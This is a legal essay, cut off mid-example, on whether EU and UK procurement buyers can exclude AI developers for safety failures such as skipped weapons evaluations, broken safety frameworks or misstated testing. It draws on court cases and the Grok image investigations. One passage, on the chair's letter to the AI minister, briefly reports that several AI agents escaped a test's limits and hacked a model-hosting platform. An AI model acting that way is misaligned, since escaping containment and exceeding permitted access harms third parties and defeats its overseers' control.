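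Suppose, as an intermediate case, that Tarnfield tells no lies but keeps releasing dangerous models because its managers can't be bothered with the tests. The better reading of "integrity" covers more than honesty, though Tarnfield might pass if the word meant only that. *Forposta* expressly includes serious negligence in grave professional misconduct, and negligent companies are often honest. The Court has also linked integrity to reliability, which it calls the basis of a buyer's trust. And the buyer has to show only that a supplier's integrity is "questionable", which is much less than proving dishonesty.

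### Proof, and who decides

The buyer must prove the misconduct but does not need a court judgment. Mbah's abstract wrongly describes the ground as requiring a final conviction, a condition that belongs to the crimes for which exclusion is mandatory. The standard is still higher than for cartels, where "sufficiently plausible indications" are enough. A newspaper story quoting one anonymous former employee would probably not demonstrate that Tarnfield had skipped its tests, but Tarnfield's own release report might, if the weapons test results were missing from it.

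Suppliers accused of misconduct often sue, which raises the question of whether a buyer must wait for the court's decision before judging their reliability. The Court of Justice considered this in *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019). In 2017 the city of Naples ended a school catering contract with Sirio after pupils and staff got food poisoning. A regional laboratory had found coliform bacteria in samples of the food. Sirio challenged the termination in court and bid for the next year's contract. Italian law, as its courts read it, prevented the city from assessing Sirio's reliability while the lawsuit was pending, and the city gave Sirio the new contract. Meca, the rival that had taken over the terminated contract, complained.

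The Court ruled that EU law did not allow the Italian rule. The directive entrusts the decision to buyers and lets them exclude a supplier at any time during the procedure, so they need not wait for a judge. A buyer bound by someone else's assessment would also struggle to act proportionately. Under the Italian rule, a supplier could prevent exclusion on this ground simply by suing, which gave it little reason to fix its failings.

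*Meca* is the closest of the leading cases to product safety, but its authority on that point is limited. The Court decided only that Naples was free to judge Sirio, not that serving contaminated beef was grave professional misconduct. Naples also had an advantage that a buyer of AI lacks, because laboratory tests can reliably show whether meat contains bacteria.

In *Infraestruturas de Portugal* (2023), the Court of Justice considered how a buyer's judgment relates to a regulator's. Portugal's competition authority had fined Futrifer, a railway supplier, in June 2019 for anticompetitive conduct in tenders held in 2014 and 2015. Six weeks later, the state railway infrastructure company awarded Futrifer a contract worth nearly €3 million for creosoted sleepers and bolts. Toscca, a losing bidder, sued. Under Portuguese law, a company could be excluded from future contracts for such an infringement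 only if the competition authority itself had banned the company.

The Court held that Portugal could not reserve the decision for the regulator. Where a specialised authority investigates the kind of breach in question, the buyer must in principle rely on the result of that investigation, and a fine can carry particular weight. But the buyer then has to judge for itself whether it can trust the supplier, taking account of proportionality. If the regulator has made no decision, the buyer must still make its own assessment.

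The buyer must also give reasons for excluding a supplier, or for keeping a supplier despite a ground for exclusion. An excluded supplier can use the reasons to decide whether to sue, and rivals can use them to decide whether to challenge a decision not to exclude. When the case returned to Portugal, the country's highest administrative court (Supremo Tribunal Administrativo, 2024) said that the buyer's reasoned judgment should be based on the regulator's completed proceedings.

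The case concerned the separate ground for anticompetitive agreements, but much of its reasoning covers every optional ground. The AI Office also has its own procedure for investigating developers, like a competition authority. A buyer would therefore be wise to assume that the same division of labour applies.

### National decisions on related breaches

No German or Italian ruling appears to treat a data protection breach as grave professional misconduct, although data protection seems a natural comparison for AI safety, since it is also technical and has a specialised regulator that can impose fines. In a 2024 case before the OLG Düsseldorf, a German appeal court, a losing bidder argued that the winner's offer did not meet the tender's mandatory requirements because it would send personal data unlawfully outside the EU. This is easier to establish than misconduct because it requires no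 proof of gravity or doubtful integrity. A buyer of AI could similarly make particular safety tests a requirement of the tender, although this would catch only defects in the offer itself. Courts in other member states may have dealt with product safety or cybersecurity failures as misconduct.

Italian legislation offers a more direct route to exclusion. Article 98 of Italy's 2023 procurement code lists an enforceable penalty from the competition authority "or another sector authority" among the circumstances that can show grave professional misconduct. The penalty must be relevant to the subject of the contract. A court could naturally treat a Commission fine under the AI Act as such a penalty, at least where the contract is for AI.

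### Applying the test to AI safety failures

A false statement about safety testing is the clearest case. If Tarnfield exaggerates how long outside experts had with its model, a buyer without technical knowledge can check by asking the experts for their access dates. The statement affects Tarnfield's professional credibility and calls its integrity into question. Tarnfield's best defence would be that it made an honest mistake, and correcting the report quickly would support that defence.

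Breaking a binding AI law can also qualify, depending on how and why the developer broke it. Concealing the hospital break-in is serious because it leaves the AI Office unable to respond. Failing to update one line of technical documentation also breaches a legal duty, but it is trivial. If Tarnfield secretly drops the human reviewers it promised a city council, that could be grave misconduct under the German test for contract breaches, because Tarnfield has acted intentionally and to save money. However, buyers may prefer to use another EU exclusion ground, which is designed for failures in earlier contracts.

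An accident that breaks no rule is not grave professional misconduct. Nobody had foreseen the medical advice, so Tarnfield showed neither intent nor serious negligence. But if doctors report the fault in January and Tarnfield is still selling the unchanged model in June, the buyer can cite five months of inaction as evidence of one or the other.

### Broken promises

A developer's own safety framework is usually voluntary, which makes it less certain that breaking one is "wrongful". The Bavarian court described grave misconduct as breaches of law and sometimes of contract, and breaking a promise on a company website may be neither. The Court of Justice's wording in *Forposta* is broader, but it still requires wrongful conduct as well as an effect on professional credibility. Making a poor product, for example, may damage a company's credibility without being misconduct.

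Whether dropping a promise counts as misconduct depends mostly on whether other people were entitled to rely on it. Tarnfield told governments, customers and the public that it would test whether every model could help with biological weapons, and it presumably won business by making that promise. If it quietly releases a model untested, it lets them go on believing something false, which is close to giving false information about its tests. If it announces beforehand that it is dropping the commitment and explains why, customers can judge for themselves. They may think worse of Tarnfield, but a buyer would struggle to call the change misconduct.

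Breaking some promises is also illegal, under either Article 55 or consumer protection rules. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it says it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect their decisions to buy. This rule fits a signed industry code better than a company's private framework, and it protects consumers rather than public buyers. Still, EU law already treats some voluntary commitments as binding once a company advertises them.

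On balance, a secret and deliberate breach of a clear safety promise should count as grave professional misconduct under the Court's test, though German courts might well disagree. If Tarnfield had promised only to "take biological risks seriously", the promise would have been too vague for a buyer to show that Tarnfield broke it.

### Negligence when experts disagree

Researchers disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. One team may think multiple-choice questions on virology are enough, while another wants laboratory trials with volunteers. If Tarnfield chose the cheaper method and respected specialists had defended it, a buyer would find it very difficult to prove serious negligence. The buyer would have the same difficulty if Tarnfield decided to release a model after borderline results.

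Disagreement over the best method does not excuse a developer that used none. Buyers have the strongest case when they can avoid the scientific dispute, by asking whether Tarnfield did what its own framework required, whether it tested the version it released, and whether managers overruled a written warning from their safety staff. A company's internal standard is especially useful evidence because the company can hardly call it unreasonable. However, this gives buyers more to hold against a developer with a demanding framework than against one with a vague framework. Buyers can reduce this disparity by also comparing the developer with the Code of Practice and with what its competitors do.

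### A worked example: the AI Office fines Tarnfield

Suppose Tarnfield releases a model in March 2027 without the weapons evaluations that Article 55 requires. In October 2028, after an investigation by the AI Office, the Commission fines it €25 million, out of a maximum of €60 million for a company of its size. Tarnfield challenges the fine in court. In January 2029, with the present directive still in force, it bids for a €4 million contract to supply a justice ministry with an assistant that summarises case files.

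The justice ministry should first check whether its own tender documents require exclusion. In *Connexxion* (C-171/15), which Mbah also discusses, the Dutch health ministry had announced that it would set aside any bid to which an exclusion ground applied. The competition authority then fined members of the winning group, but the ministry did not exclude the group because it considered exclusion disproportionate. The Court held that the ministry had to follow its published conditions, since they might have deterred other companies from bidding. This section assumes that the justice ministry's documents left it discretion.

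The three-year time limit runs from "the relevant event", and almost two years have passed since the release. In *Vossloh Laeis* (C-124/17), a German cartel case, the Court counted the three years from the competition authority's decision, not from the conduct. The same approach probably applies here, which would let the ministry rely on the misconduct until October 2031.

The ministry can rely on the Commission's findings of fact, and *Meca* strongly suggests that Tarnfield's pending challenge does not prevent this. It should still read the whole decision, not only the press release, because the AI Act permits a fine for ordinary negligence, whereas *Forposta* requires negligence "of a certain gravity". If the decision quotes a message in which the head of product tells the safety team to drop the tests because a competitor is launching on Thursday, the misconduct was intentional. If a contractor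 instead tested the wrong version of the model by mistake, the fine might be lawful but exclusion unjustified.

The ministry should have little difficulty showing that Tarnfield's conduct affects its professional credibility, because evaluating a model before release is a basic part of a developer's work and the law requires it. The ministry also has reason to question Tarnfield's integrity, since the message shows that the company knew what it had to do and put its launch date first.

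Tarnfield's strongest argument would be proportionality. It would say that summaries of court files have nothing to do with biological weapons, and that the fine was less than half the maximum. The ministry could reply that it depends on the same managers to tell it about faults in the assistant. A model that invents a line in a witness statement could do real harm, and the ministry cannot examine every summary. This reply would be much weaker if a lawyer checked each summary against the file.

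The ministry must set out this reasoning in writing. In an Italian case published by Freshfields, a court annulled an exclusion based on a competition fine because the buyer had not assessed how serious the infringement was. The Veneto administrative court, in a decision summarised by Regione Veneto, similarly required buyers to judge case by case whether doubts about the supplier are still current and matter for the contract. The ministry must therefore also consider any remedial steps, such as new rules that prevent sales managers from overruling safety staff.

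If Tarnfield has changed nothing, the ministry could lawfully exclude it. The ministry could probably also keep Tarnfield in the competition if it explained why the risk was manageable in this contract. A rival might then sue, as Tarnfield might if excluded.

The ministry's task would be much harder if the AI Office were still investigating. The ministry could act on an admission by Tarnfield or on conclusive documents. Without either, it would have to investigate a company with far more technical staff than the ministry has, during a tender that may last a few months.

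### How far the ground should extend

The first argument for including AI safety is that the Court's test covers "all wrongful conduct" affecting professional credibility, with no exception for new technologies. The competition example also shows that the test extends beyond the rules of any one profession. Buyers have few alternatives, because the list of grounds relating to professional qualities is still closed under the current directive, as the law firm De Bandt notes. If serious safety misconduct falls outside Article 57(4)(c), buyers may have to accept a developer they have good reason to distrust.

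Developers could fairly object that this makes the law unpredictable. They couldn't tell from the directive that skipping an evaluation could bar them from every public contract in a member state for three years. The uncertainty is greatest for voluntary promises, and it could lead companies to promise less, or to refuse to sign the Code of Practice as Meta did.

Buyers can answer part of this objection by stating in their tender documents which safety failures they regard as potentially grave. In *Generali-Providencia* the Court noted that the tax authority had announced its exclusion rule in the contract notice. Such a statement cannot widen the ground for exclusion, but it does warn bidders. The worry that exclusion would discourage companies from making safety promises is harder to dismiss. Limiting exclusion to secret or dishonest breaches would help, because a company could still revise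 its framework openly without risking its contracts.

Different national rules create another difficulty. Member states used to be free to leave out optional grounds, but in *Infraestruturas de Portugal* the Court abandoned its earlier case law and required all of them to adopt every ground, either as an option for buyers or as an obligation. In *Transposing Directives no longer so discretionary!*, Sanchez-Graells finds the reasoning puzzling and argues that the Court in effect gave public buyers rights against their own state, so that a buyer could ignore a national law that centralises exclusion decisions. His criticism has force, because a single expert body might well judge AI developers better than hundreds of separate buyers. For now, the judgment makes grave professional misconduct available as a ground throughout the EU, but results can still differ, and a Bavarian buyer might keep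 a developer that an Italian buyer excludes over the same fine.

Buyers' lack of expertise is the most serious practical problem. A procurement officer who normally buys office furniture cannot tell whether a virology evaluation was adequate, and, as recital 101 notes, buyers bear the consequences of a wrong decision. But the law does not require the officer to repeat the evaluation. Once the AI Office has completed an investigation, the officer can rely on the technical findings in its decision and concentrate on whether the company can be trusted. Buyers also need little technical knowledge to judge false statements or openly ignored commitments. They do need it to judge whether Tarnfield's tests were good enough, and a sensible buyer will leave that question to the AI Office.

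## Professional misconduct under the UK Procurement Act

UK law defines professional misconduct more broadly than EU law and expressly includes breaches of voluntary standards. A UK buyer can therefore more easily treat a developer's breach of its own safety promises as misconduct than an EU buyer can. But to exclude the developer, the UK buyer must also conclude that the problem behind the misconduct is continuing or likely to recur, which many buyers find hard to judge.

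The exclusion ground in paragraph 11 of Schedule 7 to the *Procurement Act 2023* applies if the buyer "considers" that there was "professional misconduct which brings into question the supplier's integrity", or if a court, regulator or other authority has ruled that there was. Misconduct by a connected person, such as a parent company or director, also counts, but only if it casts doubt on the supplier's own integrity.

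### What counts as misconduct

Under the Act, professional misconduct "includes" dishonesty, impropriety and serious breaches of ethical or professional standards. The standards must be "applicable to the supplier" but can be "mandatory or not". The word "includes" lets a buyer rely on other kinds of misconduct, though an exclusion will be easier to defend if it is based on a kind the Act names.

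The Act does not define dishonesty. An English court would probably use the Supreme Court's test from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Under that test, the court establishes what the person actually knew or believed, then decides whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. If Tarnfield's staff wrote that outside experts had tested a model for six weeks, knowing that it was four days, they were dishonest. Copying the figure from an older report by mistake would not be dishonest, but leaving the error in place after an expert had pointed it out might be. Lies to investors count too, not just lies to public buyers.

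Impropriety is vaguer. Welsh Government guidance, which is worded almost identically for English buyers, suggests that it means failing to act in good faith, or breaching trust where people expect professional trust. This could cover a supplier that has neither lied nor broken a standard. Suppose Tarnfield threatens to deny the outside experts access to all its future models if they publish a critical report. Everything it tells the public may be true, but it has still interfered with the checks that the public relies on.

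The misconduct must also be serious enough to cast doubt on the supplier's integrity, and the Welsh Government points out that even dishonesty does not always meet this test. For example, a buyer would struggle to justify excluding a developer for exaggerating the attendance at its recruitment fair.

### The buyer's own finding

The word "considers" gives buyers some room for judgement. Another ground in Schedule 7, for modern slavery offences, requires the buyer to consider that there is "sufficient evidence" of the offence. Paragraph 11 doesn't include that phrase, but if an excluded supplier sued, the buyer would still need evidence to show that its view was reasonable.

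Finding that evidence may be harder. Suppliers declare whether any exclusion ground applies to them, and without a ruling, the misconduct ground applies only if a buyer considers that there was misconduct. Tarnfield could answer "no" in good faith if it believed that skipping the weapons tests was regrettable but did not reflect on its integrity. The procurement lawyers Foster, Calder and Fletcher (2026), in *How procurement processes are evolving*, report that authorities still rely on what suppliers disclose and do not investigate independently. Buyers who rely on AI developers' disclosures in this way will miss most safety failures that do not reach the news.

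### Rulings by courts and regulators

A buyer with a ruling does not have to prove the facts itself, but it is unclear what the ruling must contain. Paragraph 11 requires a ruling that the supplier engaged in "such professional misconduct", meaning misconduct that brings the supplier's integrity into question. A strict reading would cover little beyond professional disciplinary cases. A data protection regulator, for example, decides whether a company broke data protection law and has no reason to rule on the company's integrity as well.

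The Welsh Government reads the words more broadly, to include criminal convictions and regulators' decisions that a company breached a standard. That is the better reading, since Parliament mentioned regulators and presumably expected buyers to use their decisions. The buyer would take the facts from the decision and judge for itself what they mean for the supplier's integrity.

A foreign ruling probably counts under paragraph 11 of Schedule 7. Several of the Schedule's competition grounds mention foreign authorities and paragraph 11 does not, so a supplier could argue that Parliament left them out deliberately. But those grounds refer first to particular British prohibitions and needed extra words to cover foreign equivalents, whereas paragraph 11 names no British law. If the Commission fined Tarnfield under the AI Act, a UK buyer could probably treat the decision as a ruling. If a court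 disagreed, the buyer could still use the decision as evidence for its own finding of misconduct.

Regulators often resolve a problem without ruling on it. In October, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported that ten developers had changed their data practices under the supervision of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Such changes may protect people sooner than a long enforcement case would, but they leave buyers without a ruling to cite.

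### Whether a safety framework is a professional standard

For AI developers, much depends on the words "applicable to the supplier", because developers write their own safety frameworks.

The argument for counting a safety framework as an applicable standard starts with the phrase "mandatory or not". A voluntary standard normally applies to a company because the company has adopted it, so the phrase would have very little effect if adoption were not enough. A developer that publishes a framework and tells governments and customers that it follows it has clearly adopted it. The Welsh Government's examples of applicable standards support this view. They include voluntary industry codes that a supplier has signed and "internal policies or statements of company values", and a safety framework is an internal policy.

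Developers could reasonably reply that a company's own safety framework is not a professional standard. In the ordinary sense, professional standards come from outside the company, as accounting standards do, and outsiders can use them to compare firms. Tarnfield wrote its own framework, chose the tests and set the pass marks, and it could rewrite the framework the day before releasing the model. A court might also decide that the Welsh Government went too far by including company values, which have little practical effect at some firms.

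Paragraph 11 covers "ethical or professional" standards, which weakens the objection that the company wrote the framework itself. Even if building AI models is not a profession, a promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is an ethical standard, and a company can set such a standard for itself.

The power to rewrite the framework matters more, but mainly because it affects whether there was a breach. A buyer should judge Tarnfield by the version in force on the day of the release. Tarnfield did not breach the framework if it had openly dropped the weapons tests beforehand, or if the framework allowed the chief executive to waive a test and she followed the waiver procedure. If Tarnfield skipped the tests in March and edited the framework in April to match, it still breached the March version, and the edit suggests bad faith.

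A published framework with specific promises should therefore count as an applicable standard. The buyer would still have to show that the breach was serious, so late paperwork would not be enough.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul are easier to call professional, because the companies all accepted the same text. But they are harder to break, since each company sets its own risk limits. A company that never published a framework would plainly be in breach, but one that stayed within generous limits would not.

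In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked whether such voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She wrote after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A buyer could rely on a voluntary commitment under paragraph 11, but it would first have to identify one that OpenAI had broken, and the escape alone does not prove a breach.

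European rules can also be applicable standards, because paragraph 11 is not limited to British ones. The EU's Code of Practice applies to developers that have signed it, and Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers that sell the most capable models in the EU. A council in Leeds could therefore treat a serious breach of the AI Act as professional misconduct, even though Parliament has passed nothing similar.

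Technical standards come from outside bodies, so developers cannot object that they wrote the rules themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It would apply to Tarnfield if Tarnfield were certified or advertised its compliance. Otherwise the buyer would have to show that competent developers generally follow it, which would be difficult in such a young industry. The standard also deals largely with management procedures, so many breaches would be too small to matter.

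### "Continuing or likely to occur again"

Even after a buyer establishes misconduct, section 57 makes the supplier excludable only if the circumstances that led to it are continuing or likely to recur.

The Welsh Government takes "circumstances" to include underlying problems, such as a toxic office culture or poor governance, and does not require the buyer to expect an exact repeat. If Tarnfield skipped the weapons tests because sales managers could overrule safety staff, the buyer should ask whether they still can. The buyer does not have to predict another skipped weapons test, let alone a biological attack. The test is therefore workable for AI, even though the worst harms have not happened and nobody can reliably estimate their probability.

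The Act does not define "likely". The word often means more probable than not, but in *Re H* (1996), a child protection case, the House of Lords read it as a real possibility that could not sensibly be ignored, given the gravity of the feared harm. That lower threshold suits a system designed to manage risk, though Tarnfield would argue that a reading meant to protect children has no place in a dispute about government contracts. A cautious buyer would try to show that a repeat was probable, because a court could choose either reading.

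A repeat could happen at any time and in any part of the supplier's business, but the Welsh Government suggests that buyers may want to focus on the lifetime of the contract. In that time a construction firm might take on one or two comparable projects, while a developer that releases a model every four months would face the same temptation nine times in a three-year contract. Frequent releases also help a developer that has reformed, because after a year it can point to three properly tested releases.

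According to Foster and colleagues, many procurement teams feel ill-equipped to predict whether a failure will happen again. They are unsure how to gather the information and how much assurance they need, and authorities have hardly changed their approach to exclusion.

If the buyer decides that Tarnfield is excludable, it can still let the company compete. The Welsh Government warns buyers not to use this discretion to avoid the earlier questions. A buyer that writes "we would keep them in anyway" without deciding whether misconduct occurred has not followed the required steps. If the buyer excludes Tarnfield, it must notify the government within 30 days, and the notice may lead to a ministerial investigation.

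### The Grok images

In January 2026 there was public outrage over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) describes how users had prompted it to create sexualised images of real people, mostly women but also children, without their consent. Users shared such images on the social network X, which has Grok built in.

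On 12 January, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reported that the investigation does not cover xAI because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can examine. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok through their own accounts.

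Ofcom narrowed the case in October. The case page, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), explains that in some circumstances accounts with no proof of age could still reach pornography on X. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom made no finding about the duties to protect children from harmful content. The investigation into illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, was still open in early December. Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before making a final decision.

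The ICO opened formal investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company and xAI on 3 February. The ICO (2026) said it would examine whether they had used personal data lawfully and built appropriate safeguards into Grok, and that it had not yet reached a view. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced an outcome.

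Neither regulator has yet made a ruling that a buyer could use. If both find breaches, the ICO's decision would be more useful against xAI, because it would concern the developer itself and the safeguards it built. The Welsh Government also names data protection as an example of an applicable standard. Ofcom's decision would be about how a platform handled illegal content, and a buyer could use it against xAI only if X were a connected person, which depends on how Musk's companies own one another.

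A court might rule before either regulator does. Jess Asato, a Labour MP whom users had targeted with Grok, brought a High Court claim against xAI in June. She alleges breach of data protection law and misuse of private information, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026). JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) explains that she also wants an order requiring xAI to delete the images and install permanent technical measures against new ones. The case would produce a ruling against the developer if the court found in her favour, but not if xAI settled without an admission. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) has also opened an inquiry, but only into X Internet Unlimited Company.

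A buyer that received a bid from xAI today would have to make its own finding. It could easily show that the images existed, but because users asked for them, it would also have to identify what xAI itself did wrong. That might be releasing the tool without basic safeguards, or leaving it running after learning how people were using it. The second would be easier for a non-specialist to prove, because it depends mostly on when xAI knew and when it acted.

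The buyer would then need evidence that the problem was continuing or likely to recur. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. This is useful evidence, but hosting old images is different from making new ones, and six months later a buyer would want something more recent. It could ask xAI for test results, or test the safeguards itself on photographs of adult staff who had consented. It should not use anyone else's photographs, because creating an intimate image without consent has been an offence since February 2026.

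A finding of misconduct would be defensible if documents showed that xAI knew about the abuse and chose to leave the tool unchanged. Without such documents, most buyers would sensibly wait for the ICO's findings. Even then, a buyer might let xAI compete for a contract to summarise planning applications, because that work would not involve generating images of people.

Nobody appears to have publicly asked the government to stop buying from xAI. Politicians argued instead about whether ministers should keep posting on X, which they could stop doing without any exclusion ground. The Independent reported that a Labour MP had challenged the government's use of the site, and that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, suggested there was merit in "keeping a voice" there. When reporters asked whether the government would leave, a Downing Street spokesman said all options were on the table, according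 to LBC. A motion on the UK Parliament website called for enforcement action and for the law against intimate deepfakes to take full effect.

### Comparison with the EU test

Before the Act, UK buyers used the EU's test of grave professional misconduct, which does not require a prosecution. An earlier government guide, *A Guide for Commercial and Procurement Professionals*, gave breach of ethical standards as an example of such misconduct. The change is therefore smaller than the law firm Hogan Lovells suggests when it describes the discretionary grounds as now extending to ethical and professional failings "even if not prosecuted".

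The UK Act's new wording settles that a standard can be voluntary, so a UK buyer can start from the text of the statute. An EU buyer has to argue that breaking a voluntary promise was "wrongful", and a German court might disagree.

| Kind of AI safety failure | Which definition is wider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a binding AI law | Neither | Both cover serious breaches, and a UK buyer can rely on a breach of the EU's AI Act |
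| Breaking one's own safety framework or a signed code | UK | Paragraph 11 expressly includes standards that are not mandatory |
| Misstating safety testing | UK, slightly | Paragraph 11 names dishonesty, though a deliberate falsehood should meet both tests |
| Failing safety terms in a public contract | Neither | Both can cover a deliberate or dishonest breach, and both regimes have separate grounds for failed contracts |
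| An accident that breaks no rule | Neither | There is no misconduct |

A UK buyer can exclude a supplier only if the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur, which can cancel out its advantage over an EU buyer. Suppose Tarnfield broke its framework once, under a chief executive who has since left, and has tested every model properly for two years. A UK buyer that thinks a repeat is not likely cannot exclude it. An EU buyer that has proved grave professional misconduct still can, within the time limit, unless Tarnfield proves it has met all the EU's conditions for self-cleaning.

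## Poor performance, false statements and national security

A buyer can exclude a developer without arguing about its integrity if the developer has failed on an earlier public contract, given false information in a tender or become a threat to national security. Failed contracts and false tenders are usually easier to prove than misconduct, but they cover only a developer's dealings with public bodies. The security ground currently exists only in UK law, and the official guidance on it is mostly about hostile states.

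### Failed contracts

Article 57(4)(g) of the directive lets a buyer exclude a supplier for "significant or persistent deficiencies in the performance of a substantive requirement" under an earlier public contract. The deficiencies must have led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. Recital 101 mentions suppliers that failed to deliver, delivered something unusable or behaved badly enough to cast serious doubt on their reliability. The last category matters for AI. If Tarnfield dropped the human reviewers it had promised a city council but its system still drafted benefit decisions on time, Tarnfield could say that the council got what it paid for. The council could reply that it can no longer rely on Tarnfield to do what it agreed.

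The UK equivalent is paragraph 12 of the *Procurement Act 2023, Schedule 7* (2023). It covers a supplier that committed a "sufficiently serious" breach of contract, or one that did not perform to the authority's satisfaction, had a proper opportunity to improve and did not. The buyer does not have to show a breach in the second case.

The Act defines a sufficiently serious breach as one that results in the whole or partial termination of the contract, an award of damages, or a settlement between the supplier and the authority. If Tarnfield delivers a user manual late and settles for £2,000, the breach is therefore sufficiently serious, though a sensible buyer would not exclude a supplier over it. But if Tarnfield removes every reviewer and the council lets the contract run out to avoid a dispute, the breach does not qualify, and other buyers can rely only on the misconduct ground.

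A settlement can also leave a later buyer having to establish that the supplier breached the contract. A buyer can rely on professional misconduct if it "considers" that the misconduct happened, but paragraph 12 requires that the supplier "has breached" a contract. If Tarnfield settled without admitting anything and later sued over an exclusion, a court might decide for itself whether there had been a breach.

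Buyers can avoid this problem if the first authority has published a notice. The Act requires most authorities to publish the details within 30 days when a breach has one of the three consequences, or when a supplier has failed to improve. The notice is itself a ground for exclusion, so other buyers do not have to prove the breach again. They must still conclude that the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur.

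The earlier contract can be of any size, and it can be with a foreign authority that the buyer considers equivalent to a British one. Poor performance of a contract with a ministry in The Hague could therefore give a council in Leeds grounds to exclude Tarnfield. Paragraph 12 covers only contracts with public authorities, so it would not apply to a contract with a bank, however badly Tarnfield had performed.

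### Relying on another buyer's decision

EU buyers have to do more of the work themselves, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Delta Antrepriză de Construcţii şi Montaj 93 SA v Compania Naţională* (2019) shows. Delta, a Romanian construction company, led a consortium that won a public contract in 2014. The authority ended the contract in 2017 because the consortium had used a subcontractor without permission. It then reported the termination on Romania's electronic procurement platform and put its losses at about €521,000.

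Delta later joined another consortium to bid for a contract with CNAIR, the national road company. The new consortium declared that no public contract held by any of its members had been terminated early. CNAIR found the report, asked both sides for an explanation and excluded the consortium. According to Blake Morgan's *Guidance on the meaning of the significant or persistent deficiencies discretionary exclusion*, the consortium argued that the missing permission was a minor irregularity.

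The Court held that a buyer cannot automatically infer a significant deficiency from another buyer's decision to terminate. CNAIR had to establish whether the earlier contract prohibited unapproved subcontracting, how much of the work was subcontracted and whether the work had suffered. CNAIR could then exclude the bidder if it concluded that unauthorised subcontracting had broken the relationship of trust. DeBandt's *A contracting authority has to conduct its own evaluation of the integrity* explains that the Court based its ruling on proportionality.

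An AI developer could do something similar by swapping models. Suppose a ministry approves one version of Tarnfield's model after weeks of testing, and Tarnfield replaces it with a cheaper one without asking. The ministry would then be using a model it had not tested, without knowing it. The new model may still work well, just as an unapproved subcontractor may build a good road. After *Delta*, a second buyer could treat the swap as a significant deficiency if the contract prohibited it and the ministry had terminated the contract.

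The second buyer would not have to wait for any lawsuit over the termination to end, because the Court of Justice's ruling in *Meca*, the school catering case, also applies to this ground for exclusion.

### Writing safety into the contract

This route is only as good as the earlier contract. A council that buys a chatbot on Tarnfield's standard terms may find that they promise nothing about testing or incidents, and Tarnfield cannot breach a duty it never accepted. A council that wanted to protect itself, and to leave other buyers something to rely on, could use a clause like this invented one:

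> The Supplier shall: (a) have a trained person review every draft decision before the Council sends it to a claimant; (b) not replace or retrain the model without the Council's written consent; (c) test each new version as set out in Annex 3 and send the Council all the results 10 working days before using it; and (d) report any serious incident to the Council within 48 hours. Each of these duties is a substantive requirement of this contract. The Council may give the Supplier 20 working days to correct a breach, and may terminate the contract if the Supplier does not correct it or if the breach is serious.

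The right to terminate matters most. If Tarnfield skips a test and nobody comes to harm, the council has probably lost no money and would struggle to win damages. Without a right to terminate, the breach might have none of the consequences that the exclusion rules require. The 20-day period is meant to satisfy the UK's poor-performance rule by giving Tarnfield a proper opportunity to improve. The label "substantive requirement" repeats the directive's wording, but a later buyer would still look at the duty itself.

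All four duties are easy to check. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would be harder to check, because the council would have to argue with the supplier about what it means, and the supplier would probably have better-paid lawyers.

The contract can also include the developer's own safety framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a contractual duty, so the council doesn't have to argue about whether the framework is a professional standard. The council should attach a dated copy so that Tarnfield can't change its duties by editing the framework online. For UK contracts worth more than £5 million, buyers must usually set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results. One indicator could be the share of decisions that a person reviewed.

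Developers may refuse such terms, and a small council has little power to insist. A large department, or several councils buying together, would have a better chance.

### False statements in a tender

The directive has two grounds for false statements. Article 57(4)(h) covers seriously misrepresenting or withholding information that a buyer uses to check for exclusion grounds or to apply its selection criteria, which concern the company's own capacity. Article 57(4)(i) is wider in one respect, because it includes misleading information that may materially influence the award of the contract, even if the company was only negligent in providing it. It also covers attempts to influence the buyer improperly or to obtain confidential information.

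A false answer about a developer's test results could fall under (h) or (i). It falls under (h) if the buyer asks about past testing to decide whether the company is competent to bid, and under (i) if the buyer gives points for how safely the offered model performs.

The court in *Delta* also decided that silence can be misrepresentation, so a bidder that conceals information can come under (h) if the information was likely to affect the buyer's decision. Loyens & Loeff's *Honesty is the best policy when completing the European Single Procurement Document* goes further and says bidders must tell the buyer about anything that could decide their selection. Disclosing the termination and arguing that it was a mistake would have been much safer for Delta than hiding it.

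In the UK, paragraph 13 of Schedule 7 applies if the buyer considers that a supplier acted improperly in any procurement and so "put itself at an unfair advantage in relation to the award". Improper conduct includes giving incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information, and failing to provide information the buyer requested. "Information" includes the evidence behind it, so a developer that reports a good test score but refuses to hand over the test records may be acting improperly.

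### A worked example: the wrong test results

Suppose a hospital trust wants a system that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Each bidder must have independent doctors put 1,000 questions to its model and report how many answers were dangerous. A bidder with fewer than 10 dangerous answers gets 30 points for safety, one with 10 to 50 gets 15, and one with more than 50 is rejected.

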